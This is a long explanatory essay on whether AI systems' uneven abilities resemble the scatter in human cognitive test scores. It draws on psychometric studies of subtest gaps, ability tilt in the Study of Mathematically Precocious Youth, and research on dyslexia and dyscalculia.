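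In No Priors, Karpathy adds that companies can most easily improve abilities they can check automatically, such as writing a program that passes its tests. Models can now work on programs for hours, but when he asks for a joke, he still gets the same one as three or four years ago, that scientists don't trust atoms because they "make everything up". He sees this as a sign of "some decoupling". *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025) quotes an October 2025 interview in which he made a similar argument. He called AI systems "ghosts or spirits" because they come from imitation and not evolution, but thought that developers could make them more like animals over time.

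Mitchell stresses how individual people learn. They have bodies, are curious, and act on the world to find things out, whereas a language model learns to predict the next word. Either of these accounts could be wrong even if human abilities are closely linked. For example, human abilities might go together because schools teach them together, and a change in training might make AI abilities go together too.

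### How much of this is common ground

Karpathy calls human intelligence jagged in its own way in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, and he said on the podcast that humans "definitely have some" jaggedness, according to the fuller quotation in MBI Deep Dives' *The Jagged Intelligence of Humans*. That essay argues in response that humans are just as jagged as machines. One of its examples is Isaac Newton, who wrote more about alchemy and biblical chronology than about physics and mathematics, but this shows a strange use of his time more than a missing ability. The essay's better argument is that people avoid subjects in which they would look foolish. A chatbot answers almost anything, so its weaknesses are easier to see.

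The claim that AI abilities do not hang together also needs qualifying, because scores correlate across AI models too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the average correlation between tests was 0.56 in one earlier study and 0.73 in another. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores on ten benchmarks across 156 models. An exception is the correlation of 0.04 that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge, although some of that paper's correlations rest on as few as five models.

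These figures do not refute Karpathy, because models differ enormously in size and age, and a study that mixed toddlers with adults would also find very high correlations. Correlations across models also cannot reveal a weakness that all the models share, so each model's abilities could still be very uneven by human standards.

### Where the two views part

Even Spearman noted an exception to the general pattern, in that the best musician in his school was far from the top intellectually. The comparison with AI depends on how common and how large such exceptions are, and whether AI has more of them.

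| Point in dispute | Evidence that unevenness is the rule | Evidence that human abilities are coupled |
|---|---|---|
| How uneven typical people are | Large gaps that remain on retesting | Gaps that mostly reflect measurement error |
| Whether a profile's shape matters | Shape predicts people's choices and achievements | Overall level predicts nearly all that shape does |
| Whether one ability can fail alone | Many people with dyslexia or dyscalculia and no other weakness | Difficulties that usually occur together or come from a general weakness |
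| How uneven autistic people are | Stable gaps well beyond the base rate | Gaps about as large as other people's |
| Whether one ability can soar alone | Savant skills that owe little to general ability | Savant skills that depend on general ability |
| What long practice does | Experts who excel only in their own field | Training that improves unrelated abilities |
| Whether skill depends on its setting | People who calculate well at work but badly on paper | Skills that carry over easily to new settings |
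| How specialized animals are | Species that excel at one task and are ordinary at others | Species that do well on one task and also on most others |
| How uneven AI is on human scales | Profiles about as uneven as people's on the same tests | Much more uneven profiles that keep their shape on retesting |
| Whether origins matter | Evolution and training leave similar kinds of gap | Evolution produces a breadth that AI training does not |

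## How uneven a typical person's test scores are

In a 2003 study, the neuropsychologist David Schretlen and his colleagues gave 15 tests to 197 adults without significant health problems and calculated 32 z-scores for each person. On average, a participant's best score was 3.4 standard deviations above their worst, which is the distance between a score that beats about 95% of people and one that beats about 5%. About two thirds had a gap of at least 3 standard deviations, and the smallest gap was 1.6 standard deviations. When the researchers dropped each person's highest and lowest scores, 27% still had a gap of more than 3 standard deviations.

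Donnell, Belanger and Vanderploeg (2011) found nearly the same thing in a much larger group. In *Implications of Psychometric Measurement for Neuropsychological Interpretation*, about 67% of 4,371 people living independently had a gap of at least 3 standard deviations across 21 measures.

Gontkovsky, Kreiner and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Subtest Scatter on the WAIS-IV in a Clinical Sample*, studied 638 people, most of them with a neurological, psychiatric or neurodevelopmental diagnosis. Their scores on the different parts of an intelligence test were only somewhat more uneven than those of the healthy population, so a large gap between a person's scores is poor evidence on its own that something is wrong.

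### Gaps on intelligence tests

The Wechsler tests show smaller gaps, mainly because they have fewer subtests. In the sample used to set the norms for the WAIS-III, the 1997 edition of the adult test, 87% of people had a gap of at least 5 scaled points (1.7 standard deviations) between their best and worst subtests, but only 17.4% had a gap of 9 or more.

In *The Unitary Ability of IQ and Indexes in WAIS-IV* (2015), Orsini, Pezzuti and Hulbert used the published correlations between subtests to estimate the gaps of 1,800 Americans on the next edition, the WAIS-IV. They estimated that the average gap across the ten core subtests was 6.7 points, and that about 5% of people had a gap of nearly 10 or more. They checked their method against the actual scores of 1,424 people in Italy, where it predicted an average gap of 7.3 points and the real average was 7.1. FC, the autistic man with absolute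 pitch, had a gap of 10 points, but he took thirteen subtests, so his gap is a little less rare than the American figures suggest.

Clinicians have sometimes badly underestimated how common such gaps are. A handbook by Elizabeth Lichtenberger and Alan Kaufman advised them not to interpret a person's IQ if the highest and lowest of the four index scores were 23 or more points apart. This limit was based on 1.5 times the standard deviation of an index, which is 15, because only 6.7% of people score more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. But that percentage applies to a single score, not to the gap between the highest and lowest of four. Orsini and colleagues estimated that about 39% of Americans would exceed the limit. The limit would have to be 32 points to pick out the most uneven 10%.

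In *Rates of Apparently Abnormal WAIS-4 Patterns in the Normal Population*, Carroll, Odland and colleagues (2011) used the correlations in the standardization sample to simulate test profiles, then counted how many had a large difference anywhere. At least two indexes differed by 15 points in 49% of the profiles, by 20 points in 35% and by 25 points in 16%. In 78% of the profiles, at least one subtest was three points below the profile's own average.

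The simulation's index figures are lower than Orsini and colleagues' estimates, which put about half of Americans above 19.7 points and 30% above 24.6. The two should agree because both started from correlations in the American sample. The higher estimates are probably more reliable, since the method behind them gave a midpoint of 22.2 points for the Italians, close to the actual 22.

Pearson's *WAIS-5 Score Report* (2024), a sample report for the current edition, shows how an ordinary profile can look abnormal. The 70-year-old examinee has an IQ of 111, and her ten primary subtest scores range from 9 to 15. That 6-point gap is slightly below the WAIS-IV average, and her jaggedness index (J) is 0.60. But her verbal index is 27 points above her working memory index, a difference the report lists for at most 5% of people at her ability level. That rate applies only to this pair of indexes.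 The WAIS-5 has five indexes, which make ten pairs, so the share of people with a difference that large in at least one pair will be much higher than 5%. On the WAIS-IV, which has four indexes, it was about 20%.

### Why strong correlations leave large gaps

These gaps may seem hard to reconcile with the correlations of 0.5 or 0.6 between people's broad abilities. Two subtests are enough to show that they are compatible. Digit Span, in which people repeat strings of digits, and Arithmetic correlated at 0.60 in the American WAIS-IV sample. Both have a standard deviation of 3, so the standard deviation of the difference between them is

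$$\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2 - 2 \times 0.60 \times 3 \times 3} \approx 2.68$$

If the two scores were unrelated, the typical difference between them would be 4.24. A correlation of 0.60 makes it only 37% smaller, because the difference is proportional to the square root of 1 − r, which is about 0.63 when r is 0.60.

The earlier estimate that the average of J² is about 1 − r̄ assumed a large number of tests. With only N tests, the variance of people's overall levels is (1 + (N − 1)r̄)/N. Subtracting that from the total variance of 1 gives the part within people, which is the expected value of J²:

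$$E(J^2) = 1 - \frac{1 + (N-1)\bar{r}}{N} = (1-\bar{r})\,\frac{N-1}{N}$$

With ten tests and an average correlation of 0.45, the variance within a person's scores averages 0.55 × 0.9, or 0.495. A typical J is the square root of this, about 0.70. The remaining 0.505 of the total variance comes from differences between people in overall level. A population can therefore have a strong general factor even when about half of the variation in its scores is within individuals.

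To get the expected gap between a person's best and worst scores, one more number is needed. Let d be the average gap between the highest and lowest of N unrelated scores drawn from a bell curve, which is 3.08 for ten scores. If all pairs of tests correlate about equally, then

$$\text{expected gap} \approx d_N\sqrt{1-\bar{r}}$$

If ten tests correlate with one another at 0.45, the expected gap between a person's highest and lowest scores is 2.3 standard deviations, or about 7 scaled points. This is close to the average gaps on the WAIS-IV in both countries.

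The formula also explains Schretlen's larger figure. For 32 scores, d is about 4.14. An average gap of 3.4 is 0.82 times that, and 0.82 squared is 0.67, so the average correlation must have been about 1 − 0.67, or 0.33. That is lower than among Wechsler subtests but well above zero. The table gives the expected gap, in standard deviations, for other cases.

| Average correlation | 4 tests | 10 tests | 20 tests | 32 tests |
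|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| 0.33 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.45 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 0.60 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Taking 32 tests instead of 10 widens the gap as much as a large drop in the correlation would, although taking more tests doesn't make anyone more uneven. J hardly changes, rising from 0.70 to 0.73 when the correlation is 0.45. J is therefore better than the gap for comparing people with each other, or with AI systems, when they took different numbers of tests.

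### The jaggedness index in healthy adults

*The Neuropsychological Assessment of Cognitive Deficits Considering Measures of Performance Variability* (Tanner-Eggen, Balzer and colleagues, 2015) in effect measured J in 569 healthy adults in Switzerland, aged 16 to 65. It used 20 scores from 13 tests of memory, attention, planning and spatial reasoning, and calculated the standard deviation of each person's z-scores. The median was about 0.76, which fits an average correlation between 0.35 and 0.4. Only 6.2% of the participants had a J above 1, and the highest was about 1.28. By comparison, GPT-5.4's four scores gave a J of about 2.7, although the norms used to calculate it are not very reliable.

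A person's scores can be fairly close together on the whole while the best and worst are far apart. With 20 tests, a J of 0.76 corresponds to a gap of nearly 3 standard deviations between them. Tanner-Eggen and colleagues describe this level of dispersion as relatively small and suggest that it conflicts with the claim that healthy people's scores vary a lot, but the two are compatible.

They also suggest that a value above 0.91 might be a sign of illness, and note that few healthy people reach it. But they chose 0.91 because about 16% of their healthy sample was above it, so such values are rare among healthy people by definition.

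The number of low scores per person, meaning scores below the 16th percentile, is good evidence that human abilities are positively correlated. If the 20 scores had been unrelated, only about 3% of people would have had no low scores, and fewer than 1 in 2,000 would have had ten or more. In fact, 27% had none and 5.5% had at least ten. Although 73% of participants had at least one low score, the low scores were concentrated in the same people, as the positive manifold predicts.

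### How much of the gap is measurement error

Some of the scatter in a person's scores comes from measurement error. Pearson's sample report gives each subtest a standard error of measurement, which is roughly how much a person's score would vary on repeated testing if their ability stayed the same. For the ten primary subtests, it ranges from 0.73 points for Figure Weights to 1.47 for Symbol Search, a timed test of finding matching symbols. The squared errors average 1.22, or about 14% of the total variance of 9.

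Errors on different tests are mostly unrelated, so nearly all of this 14% is variation within people. If the average correlation is 0.45, variation within people is 55% of the total, and error makes up about a quarter of that. Without error, the expected gap on ten subtests would fall from 6.8 points to 5.9, and a typical J from 0.70 to 0.61. Most of the unevenness on a good intelligence test therefore doesn't come from measurement error. Error will account for a larger share on less reliable tests.

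Scores that do not follow a bell curve can also exaggerate gaps, and Donnell and colleagues found that many common tests produce such scores. If nearly everyone gets close to full marks, one or two mistakes can put a healthy person several standard deviations below the mean. This is a milder form of the problem that lets one silly answer about a car lower a chatbot's z-score so much.

People's performance also changes from day to day. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* (Vaughan and Birney, 2023) reviews studies that tested the same people repeatedly over days or weeks. In one study of vocabulary, reasoning, memory and other complex tasks, the variation within a person was typically about half as large as the variation between people. In a 60-day study, how much a person's performance varied in one area was generally unrelated to how much it varied in another.

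Vaughan and Birney argue that some of this variation is a real feature of a person's abilities, because it may depend on the task, the situation or how the person is feeling. A surgeon who is usually excellent but occasionally poor differs from one who is always good, even if they get the same score on a single test. But a gap caused by a bad day is temporary, and when children are retested after longer periods, many of their unusual gaps have also gone. So the scatter from one session overstates how uneven a person's lasting abilities are, probably by more than the standard errors alone suggest.

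### Whether abler people are more uneven

People often assume that gifted people have especially uneven abilities. Orsini and colleagues cite research by the French psychologists Liratni and Pry in which about 87% of a gifted group had an index gap above the handbook's limit of 23 points. Orsini and colleagues conclude that the limit is wrong, not that gifted people are more uneven. But they had earlier estimated that only 44% of American children exceed the same limit on the children's Wechsler test. A limit that was too low would not by itself explain why gifted children exceeded it about twice as often. Selection could explain the difference if parents and teachers are most likely to notice children with one outstanding ability.

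Evidence from broader groups points the other way. Donnell and colleagues found that average scatter was fairly similar across levels of intelligence, although earlier studies had found otherwise. In Tanner-Eggen and colleagues' sample, the correlation between scatter and overall performance was only −0.13, so better performers had, if anything, slightly less uneven scores. Scatter increased with age. Gontkovsky and colleagues report that patients with a higher best score had a larger gap between scores, but some correlation is automatic because the gap is calculated from the best score.

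The choice of tests may explain why studies disagree. Donnell and colleagues point out that someone with a very high or very low IQ will usually be closer to average on other tests, especially those that correlate weakly with IQ. For example, Figure Weights has a loading of 0.78 on the general factor and Cancellation has one of 0.37. Someone 2 standard deviations above average in general ability would be expected to score 1.56 standard deviations above average on Figure Weights and 0.74 above on Cancellation, a difference of 0.82. The expected difference is reversed for someone 2 standard deviations below average, and zero for someone of average general ability. So mixing tests with high and low loadings should produce more scatter at both extremes, while using tests with similar loadings should not.

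### The shape of one person's scores

A person whose highest and lowest scores are 3 standard deviations apart might have scores spread fairly smoothly between them, or nearly equal scores except for one isolated talent or deficit. *Within-Person Test Score Distributions* (2023) examined which pattern is more common, using 30 measures from each of 327 healthy adults. The researchers calculated the skew of each person's scores, which shows whether they trail off further on one side, and their kurtosis, which is high when a few scores lie much further out than they would on a bell curve.

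Nobody had abnormal skew. Between 10 and 16 people, or 3.1% to 4.9%, had a kurtosis above 2, depending on how the researchers adjusted the scores for characteristics such as age and education. Chance would produce a few such cases even if everyone's scores followed a bell curve. So in healthy people, the best and worst scores are usually the ends of a continuous spread.

This supports using a bell curve to estimate the expected gap. It also makes FC look unusual, because naming 60 out of 60 notes is far outside the range of his other abilities, which his IQ subtests alone would not show. But 30 scores allow only a rough estimate of a distribution's shape, and a test battery cannot reveal an isolated talent that it does not test, such as music or calendar calculation.

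### How far apart a person's best and worst abilities usually are

With ten tests and an average correlation of 0.45, a person's best score is typically about 1.1 standard deviations above their own average, and their worst about 1.1 below. Someone of average overall ability would be at about the 87th percentile on their best test and the 13th on their worst. Someone whose overall average is 1 standard deviation above the population average would typically score about 2.1 above it on their best test and about 0.1 below it on their worst, so their worst score would be close to the average person's score on that test.

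These figures come from healthy people taking fairly conventional tests. Tanner-Eggen and colleagues, for instance, excluded people with ADHD, epilepsy, major depression and many other conditions, so people in the general population probably have somewhat more uneven scores. Adding music, physical coordination and social skill would also widen the gaps, since these are less closely related to the abilities such tests measure.

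Chilson and Schwitzgebel are therefore right that uneven abilities are normal, since a healthy person's scores are almost never nearly equal. But Karpathy's claim that human abilities are coupled also holds, because the correlations keep most people's strengths and weaknesses within a limited distance of their overall level. A brilliant doctoral student might well be mediocre at mental rotation or remembering lists, but would very rarely reason like a 10-year-old.

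## Whether the shape of a profile predicts more than its level

A healthy person's best and worst scores are usually far apart, but that gap might not help predict how the person will do at school or work. If so, human unevenness would be a poor model for the unevenness of AI systems, which can make a system useful for one job and useless for another.

Psychologists separate the level of a profile, meaning how high its scores are overall, from its shape. The simplest measure of shape is tilt, the difference between a person's scores on two abilities. Someone who scores 700 in maths and 500 in verbal reasoning on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, has a tilt of +200 towards maths. Someone who scores 600 on both has the same level but no tilt.

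### Incremental validity

The incremental validity of shape is the improvement in prediction that comes from adding it to the overall score. Researchers first predict an outcome from level alone and calculate R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the prediction accounts for. Then they predict it again from level and shape together. Incremental validity is the increase:

$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{level and shape}} - R^2_{\text{level}}$$

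Suppose a college wants to predict its students' final marks, which have a standard deviation of 10. If level correlates with marks at 0.50, it accounts for 0.50², or 25%, of the variation. If tilt is unrelated to level and correlates with marks at 0.10, it adds 0.10², or 1%. The typical prediction error then falls from 8.66 to 8.60, a negligible improvement. If tilt correlated with marks at 0.40, it would add 16%, and the typical error would fall to 7.68.

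### Patterns among subtests

Psychologists who test children often interpret small differences between subtest scores. According to handbooks, for example, a child who does badly on both Arithmetic and Digit Span may have a short attention span or poor hearing. In 1990 Paul McDermott, John Fantuzzo and Joseph Glutting advised psychologists to "just say no" to this analysis and to interpret only the full-scale IQ.

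One reason is that the patterns don't last. Watkins and Canivez (2004), in *Temporal Stability of WISC–III Subtest Composite*, examined 579 American pupils who took the children's Wechsler test twice, on average 2.8 years apart, as part of special education assessments. They followed a published guide to look for strengths and weaknesses on 12 subtests and 54 subtest combinations. The average child had six or seven strengths or weaknesses at each testing, so a psychologist would nearly always have found something to interpret.

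Watkins and Canivez used kappa, a measure of agreement, to check whether a child's strengths and weaknesses were the same both times. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. The median was 0.02 for single subtests and −0.01 for combinations of subtests, so knowing that a child had a particular strength at 9 did not help predict whether the child would have it at 12.

Measurement error is unlikely to explain all of this. On the current adult test, it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation within a person's subtest scores, so a quick retest should give a similar profile. Sorting children into categories also loses information, because a child who moves from slightly above a cut-off to slightly below it counts as a disagreement, but kappa was still 0.52 when Watkins and Canivez sorted the same children by whether their IQ was below 70. The children's relative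 strengths probably changed much more than their overall level did as they grew.

Even a gap of 11 points or more between a child's verbal IQ and performance IQ (a score for visual and practical tasks) recurred on the second test no more often than expected by chance. Most of these children had learning disabilities, and only those still in special education took the second test, so other children's profiles may be more stable.

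### Whether scatter makes IQ meaningless

Many textbooks agree with Lichtenberger and Kaufman's handbook that psychologists should disregard a person's IQ if their index scores are far apart. On this view, an IQ of 110 is meaningful for a person with four index scores near 110 but means very little for someone whose scores range from 90 to 130.

Slaughter (2023), in *Structural and Incremental Validity of the Full-Scale IQ*, tested this on 1,211 people assessed at a university clinic, 616 of whom had significantly uneven index scores. In the uneven group, IQ still strongly predicted achievement in school subjects. The four index scores together added significantly to the prediction, but each one added only a trivial amount. Earlier studies of children, including some by Watkins and Ryan McGill, reached much the same conclusion.

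Catherine Fiorello and her colleagues disagree. In 2002 they reported that IQ mostly reflected what the index scores had in common in children with flat profiles, but mostly what was unique to each score in children with uneven profiles. This is partly because they grouped the children by how much their scores differed, and scores that differ more have less in common. An average of dissimilar scores can still predict well, especially for school achievement, which draws on several abilities at once.

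### Tilt among precocious children

The best-known evidence that shape matters comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley founded in the United States in the early 1970s. It recruited children whose SAT scores before age 13 put them in the top 1% for their age. Such children get nearly full marks in every subject on ordinary school tests, so those tests cannot show tilt, but an exam meant for 17-year-olds produces a wider spread of scores.

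In his thesis, *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, Park (2007) followed up 2,409 of them about 25 years later. The thesis is a version of a paper he published that year with David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow, who run the study. He defined level as the sum of a child's maths and verbal scores and tilt as maths minus verbal. The two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02.

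Participants who later obtained a patent had averaged 626 in maths and 471 in verbal reasoning as children. Those who later published a novel, play or other literary work had averaged 561 in maths and 567 in verbal reasoning. The two groups' levels did not differ significantly, but their tilts differed by 1.67 standard deviations. If tilt follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen patent holder would have a stronger maths tilt than a randomly chosen author about 88% of the time.

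The difference in tilt was nearly as large, at 1.62 standard deviations, between people with tenure-track posts in science and those in the humanities. It was smaller, at 0.71, between people whose highest qualification was a bachelor's or master's degree in these fields. Park's figure of only 0.63 for doctorates looks like a misprint, because the average tilts of the two groups were 162 points apart, about the same as for patent holders and authors.

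Level also mattered, since people who earned doctorates, got tenure-track posts, published literary work or obtained patents had significantly higher overall childhood scores than the other participants. Tilt mainly predicted which kind of success they had. It could not be used to pick out the future authors, because only about 37 of the 2,409 participants became authors and many others had a similar tilt.

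Boys had a stronger maths tilt than girls, by 0.72 standard deviations, and were much more likely to obtain patents. Some of the link between tilt and field might therefore reflect what families and schools expected of boys and girls. But in a broader sample, the psychologist Thomas Coyle found that tilt predicted field within each sex.

Later research on the precocious children mostly extends these results. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes a 2019 follow-up in which participants who were stronger in maths than in verbal reasoning at 13, and who had strong theoretical and economic interests, were more likely to become professors or executives in scientific and technical fields. Because the follow-up combined tilt with interests, it doesn't show how much tilt contributed by itself. The newest paper from the study listed in Lubinski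 (2026) was published in 2025 and covers what the participants think of their education as adults.

### Spatial ability

The SAT does not test spatial ability, such as imagining how an object would look from another side. Researchers tested some of the precocious children on spatial ability at 13. Adding the results to the children's maths and verbal scores improved predictions of their later creative and scholarly work, especially in science and technology, according to Vanderbilt University's *early spatial reasoning predicts later creativity and innovation* (2013). A talent search that used only the SAT would miss some children with strong spatial ability.

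Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2009), in *Spatial Ability for STEM Domains*, found a link between spatial ability and careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) in a much broader group of about 400,000 American high-school students, followed for at least 11 years. By itself, this link is weaker evidence about shape, because students with high spatial ability also tend to have a high overall level. The result for the precocious children is more informative because it measures only what spatial ability predicts beyond other scores.

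### Tilt in ordinary students

Tilt might matter more among precocious children than in the general population, because their levels are all high and so vary less, which leaves level less able to predict anything. In *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria*, Coyle (2018) reviews his studies of a representative sample of 8,989 young Americans, in which he compared their college entrance test results with their later degree subjects and jobs. A one-standard-deviation difference in tilt went with a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations in whether people chose STEM or the humanities.

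In another study, Coyle and his colleagues removed the general factor from the SAT scores of 160,670 college students and used what remained to predict their grades. Strength in maths went with better grades in STEM courses and worse grades in the humanities, and verbal strength went with the opposite pattern. These effects averaged only about 0.17, perhaps partly because grades are less reliable than test scores.

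Coyle explains tilt by how people invest their limited time. A teenager who spends it on maths gets better at maths and falls behind in other subjects. If he is right, tilt may partly result from interests that would have led the teenager to a STEM degree anyway. Investment could also explain how an early tilt can predict a career decades later even if the tilt fades. A child who is slightly better at maths may choose more maths classes, and those choices may shape the child's career.

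### Specific abilities at work

In 1994 Malcolm Ree, James Earles and Mark Teachout argued that predicting job performance takes "not much more than g". *Aligning Predictor-Criterion Bandwidths* reports that researchers who hold this view point out that adding specific abilities usually raises R² by only about 0.02. It also notes that specific abilities have added more when researchers matched them to the job, such as quick perception for work that requires fast, accurate responses to simple signals.

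Kell and Lang (2017), in *Specific Abilities in the Workplace*, argue that the standard method favours g. They describe an analysis of the Wilde test, developed to select German civil servants. When the researchers entered g into the model first, it explained 19% of the variation in job performance, and seven specific abilities added only 4.4%. But when they used relative importance analysis, which does not give g priority, verbal comprehension ranked as more important than g.

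An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose g alone explains 20% of job performance, verbal ability alone explains 18%, and the two together explain 22%. If g enters the regression first, it accounts for 20 points and verbal ability adds 2. If verbal ability enters first, it accounts for 18 and g adds 4. One form of relative importance analysis averages the two orders, which assigns 12 points to g and 10 to verbal ability, for the same total of 22.

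Kell and Lang consider both methods legitimate. Relative importance analysis can help an employer decide which single test to use, but it does not change how much specific abilities add to a prediction that already includes g. Whether shape is useful depends on that addition, which was modest in the Wilde data.

Kato and Scherbaum (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance*, tested whether tilt predicts job performance among 23,994 American workers in 80 jobs. Tilt that matched the job's needs correlated with supervisors' ratings at only 0.04 on average. Adding tilt to g raised R² by an average of 0.007, and by 0.003 when the prediction already included the main specific ability the job required. But nothing on the test predicted these ratings very well, and g explained only about 5% of their variation. The data are also several decades old and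 include few scientists or engineers.

Researchers still disagree about specific abilities. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* cites many studies in which these abilities added little, as well as a 2017 article in which Kevin Murphy called it "premature" to dismiss them.

### Why level predicts success and tilt predicts direction

These findings fit together once the outcome is taken into account. Suppose success in some field depends on maths (M) with weight a and on verbal ability (V) with weight b. The prediction can be rewritten in terms of level and tilt:

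$$aM + bV = \frac{a+b}{2}(M+V) + \frac{a-b}{2}(M-V)$$

If both abilities help equally, a equals b and tilt adds nothing to the prediction. This is why level predicts broad outcomes such as overall school achievement. If people choose science because they are better at maths than at verbal tasks, a is positive, b is equally negative, and only tilt predicts the choice. Park found something close to this when he compared people who had succeeded in the two fields.

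Level does surprisingly well even when only one ability matters. Suppose success depends entirely on maths, and maths and verbal ability correlate at r. Of the variation in success that the two scores can predict, the shares associated with level and tilt are

$$\text{level: } \frac{1+r}{2}, \qquad \text{tilt: } \frac{1-r}{2}$$

If two abilities correlate at 0.6, level accounts for 80% and tilt for 20%. Real outcomes involve more than two abilities, but the figures from real data are similar. Coyle cites an analysis by Robert Thorndike in which g accounted for 80 to 90% of the predictable variation in school achievement. In the Wilde data, specific abilities added about a fifth of what the tests could explain.

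Tilt therefore affects what people choose to do much more than how well they do it. Its average effect was about 0.35 for degree subjects and jobs but only 0.04 for supervisors' ratings. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because people badly suited to a job often avoid it or leave, so those who stay have more similar tilts.

Someone reading a person's profile should therefore start with its level, then look for large differences between broad abilities, and ignore most differences between single subtests. For the 70-year-old in Pearson's sample report, IQ best predicts how she would do on a new mental task. The large gap between her verbal and working memory scores might help her choose between two activities, although retesting her first would be wise.

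This advice works less well for AI systems, because a system's overall score can be a poor guide to its separate abilities, as it was for GPT-5.4. The human evidence on tilt is also mostly about which careers people choose, a choice chatbots don't make. The shape of an AI system's profile matters because it affects how well the system does each task, and task performance is where tilt has the smallest effects in people.

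## Dyslexia and dyscalculia: can one ability fail while the rest stay intact?

Most healthy people's scores are spread fairly smoothly, but in dyslexia and dyscalculia one skill appears to fail while the others stay normal.

In 1896 the English doctor William Pringle Morgan described Percy, a boy who had severe difficulty learning to read despite normal eyesight, adequate teaching and average intelligence. Percy learned well when people explained things aloud. According to *Understanding Dyslexia in the Context of Developmental Language Disorders*, Percy was the first documented case of childhood dyslexia, a lasting difficulty with reading and spelling.

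Many people with dyslexia eventually read accurately but remain slow. *ERPs Reveal the Time-Course of Aberrant Visual-Phonological Binding in Developmental Dyslexia* compares 18 dyslexic readers with 18 typical readers of similar IQ. The dyslexic group read 98% of words correctly, compared with 99% for the typical group, but took about 51% longer. The two groups' reading times differed by 2.2 standard deviations and their verbal IQs by only 0.15.

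Dyscalculia is a similar difficulty with numbers. The neuropsychologist Brian Butterworth, in *About Dyscalculia*, describes a 30-year-old man he calls Charles, who had a degree in psychology but had failed the school maths exam that universities normally require. Charles could not estimate what his shopping would cost, check his change, or work out 37 − 19 on paper, and he had to use his fingers to tell whether 9 is bigger than 3. Butterworth also diagnosed Paul Moorcraft, who had got hundreds of phone numbers wrong. Moorcraft lost a girlfriend because of one of these mistakes, according to Scientific American's *Numbers Games Devised to Aid People with "Dyscalculia"*.

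### Why reading fails

The leading explanation of dyslexia is a weakness in processing speech sounds, called a phonological deficit. To read an unfamiliar word, a child has to know that spoken words consist of separate sounds, match letters to those sounds and blend them. A child who cannot easily hear that "cat" without its first sound is "at" will find this hard. Conversation rarely requires taking words apart like this, so the same child may speak and reason well.

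Made-up words are a good test of this explanation because nobody can recognize them from memory. The 18 dyslexic readers read 88% of them correctly, compared with 95% for the typical readers, a much larger gap than for real words. They also took about 40% longer to name a series of familiar items aloud. Slow naming is common in dyslexia, but researchers disagree about how much of it comes from difficulty processing speech sounds and how much from difficulty quickly retrieving the words for what one sees.

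In *Toward a consensus on dyslexia*, Carroll, Holden and colleagues (2025) judge that the evidence for weak phonological skills as a cause of dyslexia is stronger than the evidence for problems with vision or visual attention. But phonological skills do not explain all the differences between dyslexic readers, some of whom have no obvious phonological weakness.

### Why arithmetic fails

Researchers agree that people with dyscalculia have trouble calculating and remembering facts such as 8 × 7 = 56, but they disagree about the cause. Butterworth proposes that humans inherit a basic capacity to represent how many things are in a set, and that this capacity is weak in people with dyscalculia. Even in their first week, babies look longer at a display when the number of things in it changes. A child without this capacity would have little to connect words like "seven" to.

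*Developmental dyscalculia and basic numerical capacities* (Landerl, Bevan and Butterworth, 2004) compared 31 children aged 8 and 9 who had dyscalculia, reading difficulties or both with children who had neither. Those with only dyscalculia had high-average IQ, vocabulary and working memory, but did poorly on basic number tasks. According to *An open trial assessment of "The Number Race"*, they were slower than other children at choosing the larger of two numbers, but not at comparisons that did not involve number. They were also worse at subitizing (seeing at a glance how many things are in a small group). Children with only reading difficulties had mild problems, and only on tasks that required speaking.

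The groups were small, and the researchers looked for children whose arithmetic was at least three standard deviations below the comparison group's average. So the experiment is good evidence that a fairly isolated number deficit can exist, but not that it is common.

A rival theory is that people with dyscalculia have a normal sense of quantity but have trouble connecting symbols to quantities. *Innate or Acquired* calls this an access deficit. A child with this problem might immediately see that eight dots are more than five, yet be slow to decide that 8 is more than 5. Both theories predict slowness with digits, so comparing groups of dots is the crucial test. In 2007 Laurence Rousselle and Marie-Pascale Noël reported that children with maths difficulties were worse than others at comparing digits but not groups of objects, which favours the access theory. Poor subitizing is evidence for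 Butterworth's theory, but the evidence is weaker if children have to say the number aloud, because number words are symbols too.

Children who struggle with maths may have different underlying problems. Träff, Olsson and colleagues (2017), in *Heterogeneity of Developmental Dyscalculia*, gave a broad set of tests to four children with similar maths difficulties and found that their other strengths and weaknesses varied greatly. A survey of 11,652 schoolchildren in Havana, described in *Numerical Cognition after Brain Injury*, found that 3.4% were weak at basic number tasks, and almost all of these had trouble calculating. Another 9.35% calculated badly without any such weakness. So for roughly three quarters of the children who were bad at arithmetic, the difficulty needs an explanation other than weak basic number skills, such as poor teaching or weak memory.

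Children with dyscalculia remain slow at number tasks. Landerl (2013), in *Development of numerical processing in children with typical and dyscalculic arithmetic skills*, tested 41 such children five times over two years. They took longer to respond than children with typical arithmetic skills did.

### The rise and fall of the discrepancy definition

For much of the twentieth century, experts defined dyslexia by comparing a child's reading with their intelligence. In 1968 the World Federation of Neurology described it as children's failure, despite conventional teaching, to attain language skills "commensurate with their intellectual abilities." Under this discrepancy definition, which treats IQ as a measure of potential, a bright child who reads badly has a specific problem, while a child with a low IQ who reads equally badly is doing about as well as expected.

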